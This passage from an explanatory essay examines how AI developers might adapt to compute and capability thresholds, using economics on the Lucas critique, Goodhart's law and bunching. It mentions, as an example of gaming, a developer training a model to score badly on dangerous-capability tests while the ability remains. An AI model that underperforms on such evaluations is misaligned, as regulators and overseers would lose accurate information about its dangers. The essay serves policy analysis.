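# How AI developers adapt to compute and capability thresholds

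## What the thresholds are and how a developer can respond to them

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have written rules that apply only to the most powerful AI models and the firms that build them. These rules use two kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule treats a model or its developer differently. A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, at which a rule calls for stated safeguards. Developers know where both thresholds lie. Crossing one means spending money and time, so developers have reason to care which side a model falls on, and they often have some control over it.

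President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology. President Trump has since revoked it. The thresholds that matter now are in European law, the laws of two American states and developers' own policies.

### Training compute as a proxy for risk

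Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second and measures how fast a chip works.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a worked example with the A100, an Nvidia chip for AI work with a rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip at full speed for a week performs

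312 × 10^12 × 604,800 ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP therefore equals about 53,000 chip-weeks, or 5,300 of these chips running for ten weeks. The threshold in the American state laws, 10^26 FLOP, is ten times higher. Real training runs need more chips than this because chips run below their rated speed.

Rules use training compute as a proxy for risk because it is easy to measure and is related to how well a model performs. Researchers have found that as compute grows, along with the data and the size of the model, the model's loss falls fairly smoothly, a pattern described by scaling laws. Loss is the amount of error in a model's predictions, for instance when it predicts the next word of a text. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks, which means they can also do more harm if someone misuses them or if they fail while many people rely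 on them.

Training compute is a poor proxy for risk. Abilities can appear suddenly. Early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but many dangerous tasks are themselves all-or-nothing. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well their targets can defend themselves. And some dangerous models need little compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites MegaSyn, a drug-design tool that found tens of thousands of toxic molecules in under six hours when its users set it to look for them. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, still call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk".

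Lawmakers accepted compute as a crude proxy because it has practical advantages that better measures lack. A developer can estimate a training run's compute before the run begins, using the model's design and the amount of data. A recital of the EU's AI Act notes that providers can know before training ends whether they will cross the threshold. Counting compute takes little effort, and outsiders can check the count, since cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour and don't need to see the model's design or data to do so. Large training runs are also expensive, so the thresholds spare universities and most small firms. On Heim and Koessler's optimistic 2024 figures, the final run alone costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26.

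California wrote some of this reasoning into SB 53. The law directs a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, and to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple the test for coverage is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation.

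Regulators and researchers disagree about which training compute should count toward a threshold. After the main training run, called pre-training, developers improve a model with smaller amounts of training and other techniques, and the gains can match those from a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, arguing that fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total when they wrote and that nobody could keep re-measuring every modified version. The EU and California also count the later training. When Heim and Koessler wrote, there was no standard way to measure training compute, which could benefit a developer near a threshold.

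Most of the literature responds to these weaknesses by recommending a smaller role for compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler propose using compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer inspection, then choosing safeguards based on tests of the model itself.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is defined by a dangerous ability, regardless of the model's size. For example, OpenAI's safety framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require, has a cybersecurity level called Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a model at this level as one that, given suitable tools and access, can discover previously unknown security holes and work out how to attack through them. It can do this against many well-defended targets without a human directing each step.

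This precision requires someone, usually the developer, to find out what the model can do. Evaluators mainly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that yield a score, and red-teaming, in which people probe the model for dangerous behaviour using whatever approach seems promising. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* lists several problems with both. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change a benchmark score, as can test questions that have leaked into the training data. Two competent red teams may reach different conclusions about the same model. A test can show that a model has an ability, but failing to find one may only mean that the testers did not use the right method. Developers also get the results only after they have paid for the training.

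A single agreed number for capability would remove some of this discretion, but only if others could check it. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed shared capability limits that would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report relaying TechCrunch's coverage, reports that OpenAI's published values come from its own internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories would struggle to compare their values and that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposed limits would therefore resemble compute thresholds but lack the outside check that made compute attractive.

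The state laws combine the two kinds of threshold. Compute and revenue determine which developers must publish a safety framework. The developers then define the capability thresholds in that framework and assess their own models against them.

### The main thresholds in December 2026

The table lists the main thresholds at the end of 2026. The EU figure comes from the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online edition of that part of the AI Act. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. New York's numbers come from the amended bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. That law has been enacted but takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

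| Threshold | Who set it | Number or level | What it triggers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Parliament and Council | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of high-impact capabilities; notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | European Commission; Heim and Koessler |
| California SB 53 | State legislature | More than 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Transparency and incident reports; for large developers, also a published safety framework | AGORA |
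| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | State legislature | More than 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Transparency reports and incident reports within 72 hours; for large developers, also a published safety framework | New York State Senate |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Described levels of capability, such as Critical in cybersecurity | Stronger safeguards | OpenAI |
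| Anthropic's responsible scaling policy | Anthropic | Described levels of capability | Protective measures matched to the level | *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* |

Some of these thresholds may change soon. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework. Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law in early December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). A pending House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would use the same threshold of 10^26 operations, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

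### Five kinds of response

A developer can respond to a threshold in five ways. The examples below concern an invented company, Halden.

The most direct response is to change the model. Halden planned a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP but stops at 9 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler regard this as a weak form of evasion because, with a given design and training method, less compute produces a less capable and therefore less dangerous model. Their argument is good, but it assumes that capability has to come from training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* points out that developers can move some computation to inference, the stage at which a finished model answers requests, and get an equally capable system with less training compute. For example, the model might reason at greater length or produce many answers from which the system picks the best.

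A developer can instead change the company or the development process. Halden, with $520 million in annual revenue, sells its advertising business to an outside buyer and drops below $500 million. Moving the business into a subsidiary would not help under the two state laws, because they add up the revenue of companies under common control. A developer might change the process by handing part of the training to a contractor or using data centres in a country with looser rules.

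The third way is to choose a favourable measurement. Of three respected tests of hacking ability, Halden runs the one on which its models have always scored lowest. The choice may look defensible to outsiders because no standard test exists. A developer that runs its own tests can also put less effort into them.

A developer can also relabel a model, report less about it, or report later. Halden calls its new model a minor update to last year's and publishes no new safety report. California requires a report for a new or "substantially modified" model, and large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial.

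Finally, a developer can get the threshold changed. Halden persuades legislators to raise it from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP a few months before its next model would have crossed it. A company can change the thresholds in its own safety framework without persuading anyone else, although California requires large developers to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

Changing the model and changing the company or process are real responses, because they alter what the rule regulates. Choosing a measurement and relabelling are reporting responses, because they change only the information about the model or the company. A new threshold fits neither group, because only the threshold itself changes. If a developer trains a model to score badly on a known test of dangerous ability while the ability remains, that is a reporting response. Although the training changes the model,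 its only important effect is on the measurement.

Calling a response "real" does not imply approval, because a real response may not make the model safer. Selling its advertising business leaves Halden's model exactly as dangerous as before, and a smaller training run with more computation at inference may leave the danger nearly unchanged. Reporting responses, by definition, do not change the danger, and they also deprive regulators and the public of information about it.

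### Compliance, precaution and drift

Strategic adaptation is a change in conduct or reporting that a developer makes because of where a threshold lies. Three other things can look similar to outsiders.

A developer can respond to a threshold by complying with the rule attached to it. If it crosses 10^25 FLOP, notifies the European Commission and tests its model, it has changed its behaviour because of the threshold, which was the rule's purpose. A developer can also stay below a threshold, which is harder to judge. If it keeps material on dangerous viruses out of its training data and the model therefore never reaches a biological capability threshold, the rule has worked, because the threshold describes the danger itself. Whether staying below a compute threshold serves the rule's purpose depends on what the smaller model can do, since the rule was never meant to reduce compute for its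 own sake.

Another response is precautionary classification, in which a developer treats a model as above a threshold before the evidence settles whether it is. The developer applies the stricter safeguards in the meantime, accepting requirements that an evasive developer would try to avoid. Such uncertainty is common with capability thresholds. For example, OpenAI first judged that its model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, then concluded after further evaluations that it did.

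Drift is a change over time in which models a fixed threshold covers, caused by technical progress rather than by developers responding to the rule. Better training methods achieve the same capability with less compute, so models that would once have crossed a threshold can fall below it. Cheaper chips and bigger budgets have the opposite effect, bringing more developers over the threshold. Heim and Koessler describe improvements in efficiency as natural progress, in contrast to active circumvention. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't explain why a particular developer adopted a particular method.

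An observer can rarely tell from a single model why its developer stopped below a threshold. Suppose a capable model is trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the American threshold. The developer may have stopped there to avoid the law, or because it ran out of money, found a method that needed no more compute, or judged a larger model unsafe. Only the first is strategic avoidance. Establishing it requires evidence of what the developer would have done if the threshold had been elsewhere, either from the company's internal plans or from a pattern across many models.

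## The Lucas critique, Goodhart's law and legal avoidance

Economists encountered strategic adaptation in the 1970s, when governments tried to steer inflation and unemployment using statistical relations estimated from past data. Several of those relations changed once governments relied on them. The problem is older in law, where taxpayers rearrange their affairs around the limits set by tax codes. Research in both fields gives reasons to expect AI developers to respond to thresholds, but also reasons to think the response may be small.

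### Lucas's argument

The standard statement of the problem comes from the American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). His target was the way governments used econometric models, which are sets of equations fitted to past data. Lucas writes such a model as

y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ, ε_t).

Here y_t is the state of the economy in period t, x_t is the policy settings, such as tax rates, and ε_t is random shocks. The parameters θ are numbers that economists estimate from past data, such as the share of extra income that households spend. To compare two policies, an economist held F and θ fixed, put in each policy's values of x, and saw which gave the better result.

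The method works only if θ stays the same when policy changes, and Lucas argued that it generally doesn't. The parameters in θ summarise decisions by households and firms, which depend on what they expect, including what they expect the government to do. If the government sets x by a policy rule with parameters λ, then θ is a function of λ, written θ(λ). Changing the rule changes both x and how people respond to it, but a simulation with the old θ includes only the change in x.

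The Phillips curve is the best-known case. It is the observed tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high, and some economists read it as an offer: accept permanently higher inflation and get permanently lower unemployment. Lucas built a small model, in terms of output, to show why the offer could be empty. Each firm sees the price of its own product but can't yet see the general price level. When its price rises, demand may have shifted towards its product, which is a reason to produce more, or all prices may be rising, which is not. The firm guesses, and produces somewhat more. Adding up the firms gives

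output above trend = b × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose b is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend. An economist who plots many such years finds a steady upward line and concludes that two extra points of inflation raise output by 1%. The government then holds inflation at 4% every year. Firms come to expect 4%, the term in brackets falls to zero, and output returns to trend, even though the relation in the earlier data was real.

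The slope b can change as well. In Lucas's model

b = β × τ² / (σ² + τ²),

where β is how strongly firms react to a rise in their relative price, τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. With β = 1 and equal variances, b is 0.5. If erratic policy triples σ², b falls to 0.25, because firms learn that most price rises are general and react less to them. Lucas did not think that everything in the equation would move. β reflects technology and tastes, such as how easily a firm can store its product, and he expected it to be fairly stable. In a footnote he added that technical change also shifts parameters without anyone responding to policy, which is the macroeconomic counterpart of drift.

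A policy's effect can depend heavily on how long people expect it to last. Lucas compared a tax credit for investment that firms expect to be permanent with one they expect to last a year on average and then disappear for about five years. Firms hurry to invest while the temporary credit is available, so it had about 4.5 times the effect of the permanent one. Lucas offered this as an order-of-magnitude calculation from a simple model and thought that treating delays more realistically would shrink the ratio somewhat.

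He also qualified his conclusion in two ways that bear on AI. Models fitted to past data can still make good short-term forecasts. And when a government announces a rule that people understand, economists have some hope of forecasting the response, because everyone is reacting to the same rule. A compute threshold is an unusually clear example of such a rule, since the number is in the statute.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Daníelsson

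Charles Goodhart, a British economist then at the Bank of England, had made a related observation a year earlier. His own account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), reposted on a central-banking blog, starts with the monetary targets of the early 1970s. Central banks wanted to control inflation, so they targeted the quantity of money as an intermediate goal they could perhaps manage. Each country picked the definition of that quantity that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relations between money and income had broken down. Some deterioration was to be expected after an oil shock and a property crash, but in most countries the breakdown was worst for the measure the central bank had chosen.

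At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway joke, based on only limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the version that most people quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The Lucas critique proposes a mechanism, whereas Goodhart's law describes a pattern that could have several causes, including luck. The measure with the steadiest record before 1975 probably owed part of that record to chance, and would have done worse afterwards even if nobody had reacted. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) treats the law as a name for several distinct failures that occur when people optimize a metric too hard.

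Goodhart's law also covers responses by more actors than the Lucas critique does. Goodhart points out that authorities who have set a target want to show that they met it, so they may change their own conduct or ignore manipulation they notice. This matters for safety frameworks, in which a company both writes the capability threshold and reports whether its model has reached it.

Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, adds that using a measure to make decisions can also damage the activity being measured. In his 1976 wording, the more a quantitative social indicator is used in decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more likely it is to distort the process it was meant to monitor. In his example, once good scores on school achievement tests become the aim of teaching, the scores become a worse measure of what pupils know, and the teaching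 gets worse too. Lucas's firms respond to inflation policy without causing this kind of damage. An AI developer would fit Campbell's description if its safety staff spent their time getting models past a known test and less time looking for dangers.

The economist Jón Daníelsson applied the idea to financial regulation and stated it most bluntly: "Any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes." As a corollary, he holds that a risk model breaks down when regulators use it. *The Emperor has no Clothes* (Daníelsson, 2001) argues that market data are a product of how traders behave, so statistics from calm periods offer little guidance in a crisis. It also argues that value at risk, a standard measure of the loss that a bank should exceed only rarely, can mislead regulators. This can happen even if nobody cheats, because a model that many banks follow faithfully may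 lead them all to sell the same assets at once. Lucas's conclusion is weaker and easier to defend, because a relationship's parameters can change without the relationship breaking down.

### Strategic classification and performative prediction

Computer scientists have since written these ideas down precisely enough to prove theorems about them. Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game between someone who publishes a classifier and someone who wants a favourable result from it. The classifier f assigns each case x either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). The second player sees f and may change x into some other case y at a cost c(x, y). This player picks the y that maximises

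f(y) − c(x, y).

Crossing from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so the player will make any change that costs less than 2 to get there. The correct answer h(x) depends on the original case, so the change does not affect it. The designer wants f to give the correct answer as often as possible after people have made their changes. For example, a bank might lend only to people with three or more credit accounts, because such people used to repay reliably. Applicants with one account then open two more, which makes them no more likely to repay. A bank that foresees this requires more accounts than its old data suggested, so that only applicants who already had nearly enough find it worthwhile to open the rest.

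Performative prediction is a wider idea, which covers any prediction that changes what it predicts, whether or not anybody is gaming it. A traffic forecast that sends drivers to a quiet road, which then fills up, is an everyday example. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write D(φ) for the distribution of data that appears once a predictor with parameters φ is in use. D(φ) plays the same part here as θ(λ) in Lucas. The performative risk is the average loss on that distribution:

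PR(φ) = E_{z ~ D(φ)} [ℓ(z; φ)].

A predictor is performatively optimal if it minimizes this risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best predictor for the data that its own use produces, so refitting it would change nothing. The paper proves that repeated refitting leads to a stable predictor, though not necessarily an optimal one, when the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with one lowest point) and the data respond weakly enough to changes in φ.

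A regulator who resets a threshold every year based on the latest models is refitting in this sense, and the annual review in California's SB 53 could come to work that way. The theorem offers such a regulator little reassurance, because a yes-or-no threshold does not meet the smoothness condition, and even a threshold that has stopped changing might leave many dangerous models below it.

### Avoidance, creative compliance and the legal remedies

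Tax lawyers distinguish avoidance, which is lawful, from evasion, which is not. A taxpayer avoids tax by arranging their affairs so that none is due, and evades it by concealing tax they owe. When the invented company Halden sells its advertising business to get below $500 million in revenue, it avoids the duties for large developers. If Halden trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and reported 9 × 10^25, that would be evasion. Reporting responses can be avoidance or evasion. For example, it may be legal for a developer to run only the most flattering of three respected tests.

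The room for avoidance depends partly on whether a law is a rule or a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, while courts or regulators decide much of the content of a standard afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at excessive speed is a standard. Rules take more work to write, because somebody has to do the research in advance, but less to follow and enforce, because drivers and judges don't each have to work out what the law requires. Rules therefore save work overall when the same situation comes up often.

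A compute threshold is a rule, while a duty on any model "capable of serious harm" would be a standard. Kaplow's point about frequency favours standards more in AI than on the roads, because few developers train models near the thresholds and those models differ a good deal. But developers could not tell before training whether a standard would apply to them, and giving them that certainty was one of the main reasons for using compute. The same certainty lets developers adapt exactly. A developer can stop training at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and know that it is under the EU's line, but it can't aim to stop just short of serious harm. The EU combines the two approaches by using compute only to create a presumption about a model's capabilities.

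In *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan use the term "creative compliance" for using the letter of a precise rule to escape its purpose without breaking it. Much of their material came from British company accounts. A company that wanted its debts to look smaller could place borrowing in an affiliate that it controlled in practice but that fell outside the legal definition of a subsidiary. The debt stayed out of the group's accounts, and the auditors had no breach to report. McBarnet and Whelan doubted that vaguer principles alone would prevent this, because companies press for certainty and regulators respond with detailed guidance, which becomes another set of precise rules to work around.

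Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) apply the same term to AI in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They argue that loose guidelines for counting compute would give developers a strong incentive to comply creatively.

Tax law's main remedy is the general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the authorities disregard an arrangement that satisfies the letter of the law but defeats its purpose. The EU's version, in a 2016 directive, covers arrangements that are not genuine and whose main aims include gaining a tax advantage that defeats the law's purpose. Britain's 2013 rule is narrower and covers only arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action.

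Such an anti-avoidance rule would be hard to apply to a smaller training run. The authority would have to show that Halden had no genuine reason for the smaller run other than staying below the threshold. Halden would answer that it saved money on chips, and that would often be true. Unlike an artificial tax scheme, which produces only a tax saving, a more efficient training method is useful in itself. The rule looks more promising against sham structures, such as two affiliates that each carry out half of one training run and count the halves separately.

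### The argument applied to AI thresholds

Applied to a compute threshold, Lucas's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Lawmakers set the threshold from a correlation between compute and capability that people had observed before the rule existed.
2. That correlation depends partly on choices that developers make.
3. The rule changes what those choices cost or earn.
4. So nobody can assume that the correlation will last under the rule.

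Lawmakers relied on an earlier correlation between compute and capability, though they also had other reasons for using compute. If that correlation weakened, compute would keep its practical advantages, such as a count that is available early and can be checked. The threshold would also remain somewhat useful if regulators treated it as a first filter before closer inspection, as Heim and Koessler recommend. Such a filter can still work when many harmless models exceed the threshold, but it fails when dangerous models fall below it.

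A serious objection to the claim that developers' choices shape the correlation between compute and capability is that scaling laws are partly technical facts, which no company can change in response to regulation. The objection is right when the training method is fixed. If two models share a design and a data recipe, the one trained with more compute will normally be better, whatever the regulation.

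Developers choose the method, however. One way to separate the two parts is to write

effective compute = C × m,

where C is training compute and m is a multiplier for everything else that makes a model more capable, including better data, better design, later training and longer reasoning when the model answers. The scaling law ties capability to effective compute, but the threshold applies to C alone. Before there was a threshold, leading developers had similar reasons to choose the cheapest mix of C and m, so C by itself was a fair guide to capability. A threshold on C makes m relatively cheaper for anyone close to the line. As with the Phillips curve, one part of the relation is technical and fairly stable (Lucas's β), and another part moves with policy.

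Developers can choose how much money and how much computation to put into a model. Casper and colleagues point out that machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of computation, while data written by people is expensive but takes none. They also describe DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that V3 learned from by distillation, in which one model trains on the outputs of another. DeepSeek was not trying to stay below a threshold, so this is not evidence of a response to one, but it illustrates how far a reported figure can fall when the developer decides what to count as part of the project.

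Whether the rule changes payoffs enough to alter behavior depends on the developer. A company that already tests its models and publishes a safety framework has few extra duties to escape. Adapting is also expensive, because human-written data costs money, new methods take engineers' time, and extra reasoning adds to the cost of every answer, which adds up for a popular model. For a developer planning a run far above the line, adapting will usually cost more than complying. The rule's expected duration also matters, as it did for Lucas's tax credit. A developer may redesign its training for a threshold that it expects to govern its next five models, but not for one that it expects lawmakers to change next year.

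A similar argument applies to capability thresholds. A company that sets one relies on a link between test results and dangerous ability, but it observes that link while developers are trying to get high scores. If a high score triggers expensive safeguards, the developer has less reason to look for the prompts and tools that would bring out the model's full ability. The score may then fall even though the ability hasn't changed.

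The argument supports only the conclusion that the correlation may change, which is weaker than Daníelsson's claim that it will break down. Some writers on AI regulation claim more than the argument supports. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) states that developers learn to design systems around regulatory categories and may split up or rebrand systems to avoid thresholds, but it offers no data on how often this happens.

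Economists have often struggled to find the effect that Lucas described, which is a reason for caution. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, examined every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found almost no empirical evidence for the critique. They use British demand for money as a counterexample, applying a test of super exogeneity, which is roughly a test of whether a relation stayed constant while the process behind its explanatory variables changed. Money demand was also among the relations whose breakdown prompted Goodhart's joke. The two findings could both be correct, because a crude equation can break down while a better one for the same economy holds. Estrella and Fuhrer, two Federal Reserve economists, found that some models with explicit expectations, the kind Lucas's argument favours, may be less stable than older models without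 them.

Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, reply that the usual tests are too weak to find the effect. They simulated an economy designed so that people respond to central bank policy, then changed that policy by about as much as the Federal Reserve changed its own around 1980. The tests had little power to detect the resulting break because they assume that random errors are equally large before and after a policy change, and this change had made them smaller. When Lubik and Surico allowed for the change in error size, they found the instability in both the simulated data and actual American data.

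Their reply is convincing about the tests, but it concerns one unusually sharp change of policy, and a smaller change might still have no detectable effect on behaviour. AI developers also differ from households in ways that could make them respond either more or less to a policy change. Most households do not know their central bank's policy rule, while the handful of companies near a compute threshold know the exact figure and employ lawyers to read the rest of the law. But a developer may need months to change how it trains a model, whereas households can change their spending in a day.

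### A worked example of a notch

The figures in this example are invented. A regulator sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and crossing it costs a developer $5 million in duties. A developer can also reach the same capability with less compute by spending more on other things, such as data. Each tenfold cut in compute costs $20 million in this way, after subtracting what the developer saves on chips. A developer that planned to use C operations can therefore move down to the threshold for

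20 × log10(C / 10^25) million dollars.

It does so if the answer is less than 5, that is, if C is below 10^25 × 10^(5/20), or about 1.78 × 10^25.

| Planned compute (FLOP) | Cost of moving below the line | Duties if it stays | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^25 | $1.6 million | $5 million | Moves |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | $3.5 million | $5 million | Moves |
| 2.5 × 10^25 | $8.0 million | $5 million | Stays |
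| 10^26 | $20 million | $5 million | Stays |
| 5 × 10^26 | $34 million | $5 million | Stays |

Models planned between 1.0 and 1.78 × 10^25 FLOP all end up just below the threshold, with their capability unchanged. The regulator sees many models just below the threshold and a gap just above it. Economists call this pattern bunching and use it to detect responses to thresholds.

The overall correlation between compute and capability barely weakens. Suppose the regulator plots every model from 10^23 to 10^27 FLOP, a range of four orders of magnitude. Only the models that were just above the threshold have moved below it, none by more than a quarter of an order of magnitude, so a statistician could reasonably conclude that the old relation still holds across the whole plot. But the threshold now misclassifies every model that moved.

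More developers move below the threshold when the duties are expensive relative to the cost of replacing compute with better methods. If the duties cost d and replacing the compute lost in each tenfold cut costs k, developers move when they planned to use less than 10^(d/k) times the threshold. If better methods reduce k from $20 million to $5 million, developers move every model planned below 10^26. The same happens if k stays at $20 million but one investment in methods serves four similar models, since each then bears a quarter of the cost. If k falls below about $2.9 million, even the model planned at 5 × 10^26 is moved. A fixed cost discourages moving, and if redesigning a training run costs $5 million before any compute is saved, no developer in the example moves.

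A regulator that foresaw this could apply the lesson of strategic classification and set the threshold below the level it cares about. With the original costs and a threshold of 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, developers planning models above 10^25 FLOP would have no reason to get below the threshold, because doing so would cost them more than $5 million. But developers planning models between 5.6 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP would now spend money to get below it, even though the regulator has no need for their models to be on either side.

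The regulator could also make the duties increase gradually with compute. The threshold in the example is a notch, because the single operation that crosses it adds $5 million in costs. An ordinary income-tax bracket is a kink, because someone who earns one dollar more pays the higher rate only on that dollar. Suppose duties began at zero at 10^25 FLOP and rose by $5 million for each tenfold increase in compute. Each tenfold cut in compute would then save a developer $5 million but cost it $20 million, so no developer would make one. Regulators could grade some real duties like this, for instance by asking for more extensive tests of larger models. They could not grade notification this way, because a developer either notifies the regulator about a model or does not.

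## Company-size thresholds in labour and securities law

Bunching was easy to identify in the invented example because the example gave every developer's original plan. Real firms rarely publish what they would have done without a rule, so economists estimate it from the number of firms at each size. They have studied two small-company exemptions in particular detail, one in French labour law and one in American securities law.

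### How economists measure bunching

Emmanuel Saez developed the modern method in 2010 for kinks in income tax. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) extended it to notches, using the records of everyone who filed a personal income tax return in Pakistan from 2006 to 2008.

The researcher sorts cases into narrow bins by size, counts the cases in each bin, and fits a smooth curve to the counts. The fit leaves out the bins near the threshold, where the rule may have moved people. The curve's values in those bins are the counterfactual, an estimate of the counts without the rule. If n_j is the actual count in bin j and n̂_j is the counterfactual count, then

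excess = sum of (n_j − n̂_j) over the bins just below the threshold

gap = sum of (n̂_j − n_j) over the bins just above it.

If everyone in the excess came from just above the threshold, the two sums should be about equal. The excess also gives the distance that the marginal firm moved, meaning the largest firm for which moving was worthwhile:

distance moved ≈ excess ÷ counterfactual number of firms per unit of size.

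Suppose the curve predicts 100 firms for each $1 million of size, and there are 200 extra firms below the threshold. Those 200 firms would have filled the first $2 million above it, so the marginal firm shrank by about $2 million.

Some people don't respond even when they would clearly gain, and researchers can use notches to estimate how many. Pakistan's income tax applied a single rate to a person's whole income, and the rate rose at each bracket. In a made-up example, the rate is 5% for incomes up to 100,000 rupees and 10% on the whole income of anyone who earns more. Someone who earns 100,000 keeps 95,000, while someone who earns 100,001 keeps about 90,000 and would have to earn about 105,600 to keep 95,000. Nobody should choose an income between 100,000 and about 105,600, because they would keep more by earning 100,000.

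Kleven and Waseem found many people in such ranges anyway. About 90% of the wage earners and 50 to 80% of the self-employed there had not responded to the notch. Some probably didn't know the rule, since people with experience of filing returns made the mistake less often. If only one wage earner in ten responds, the observed excess is about a tenth of what it would be if everyone did, so even a strong incentive can produce a small excess.

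The method needs accurate records because errors in survey answers can hide a peak. It also assumes that the distribution would be smooth without the rule and that the rule doesn't affect cases far from the threshold. Data from before the rule help check the first assumption.

The bunching approach also needs many observations. Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, collected about 161,000 yearly observations of American companies and other entities that file with the securities regulator, but still called the dataset relatively small for this purpose. Only about 22,000 of the observations were near the threshold.

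Bunching just below a threshold looks the same whether firms shrank or misreported their size, so researchers need a second measurement of the same quantity that the firm or taxpayer can't easily manipulate. Kleven and Waseem had one for wage earners, because employers report wages separately, and estimated that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was real rather than a change in reporting.

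### France's 50-employee threshold

French employers take on several duties when they reach 50 employees. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) describes the rules in force from 2000 to 2015. The employer had to hold elections for a works council, a body of staff representatives, and give it a room and a budget of 0.2% of payroll. Each of the council's three elected members could spend 20 paid hours a month on its work. The employer also had to set up a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme.

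In tax data, the number of firms peaks at 49 employees, then drops and stays lower at larger sizes. Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used this pattern to estimate the cost of the regulations. They took data on all firms from 1995 to 2007 and added the regulations to a 1978 model by Robert Lucas, in which better managers run larger firms. In their version, managers whose firms would otherwise have slightly more than 50 employees stay at 49, while those whose firms would be much larger accept the regulations, which make each worker more expensive. They found that the regulations cost the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

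According to Askenazy and colleagues, Garicano and colleagues estimated the loss to the whole economy at 3.4% of GDP. The estimate depends heavily on what happens to wages. In an earlier version of the study, Garicano and colleagues put the loss below 1% of GDP if wages could fall freely and above 5% if they couldn't. When wages can't fall to absorb the cost of the duties, jobs are lost instead. In both cases, workers lost the most and small firms gained the most.

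### Under-reporting at 49 employees

The tax data record the number of employees that the employer declares. Askenazy and colleagues also used social security records, which list every job in every private firm. Employers send these records electronically from payroll software, and inspectors look for workers who are missing from them. When Askenazy and colleagues rebuilt each firm's headcount from these records, using the same definition as the tax return, the peak at 49 disappeared and the distribution was smooth around 50 in both years they plotted, 2006 and 2015.

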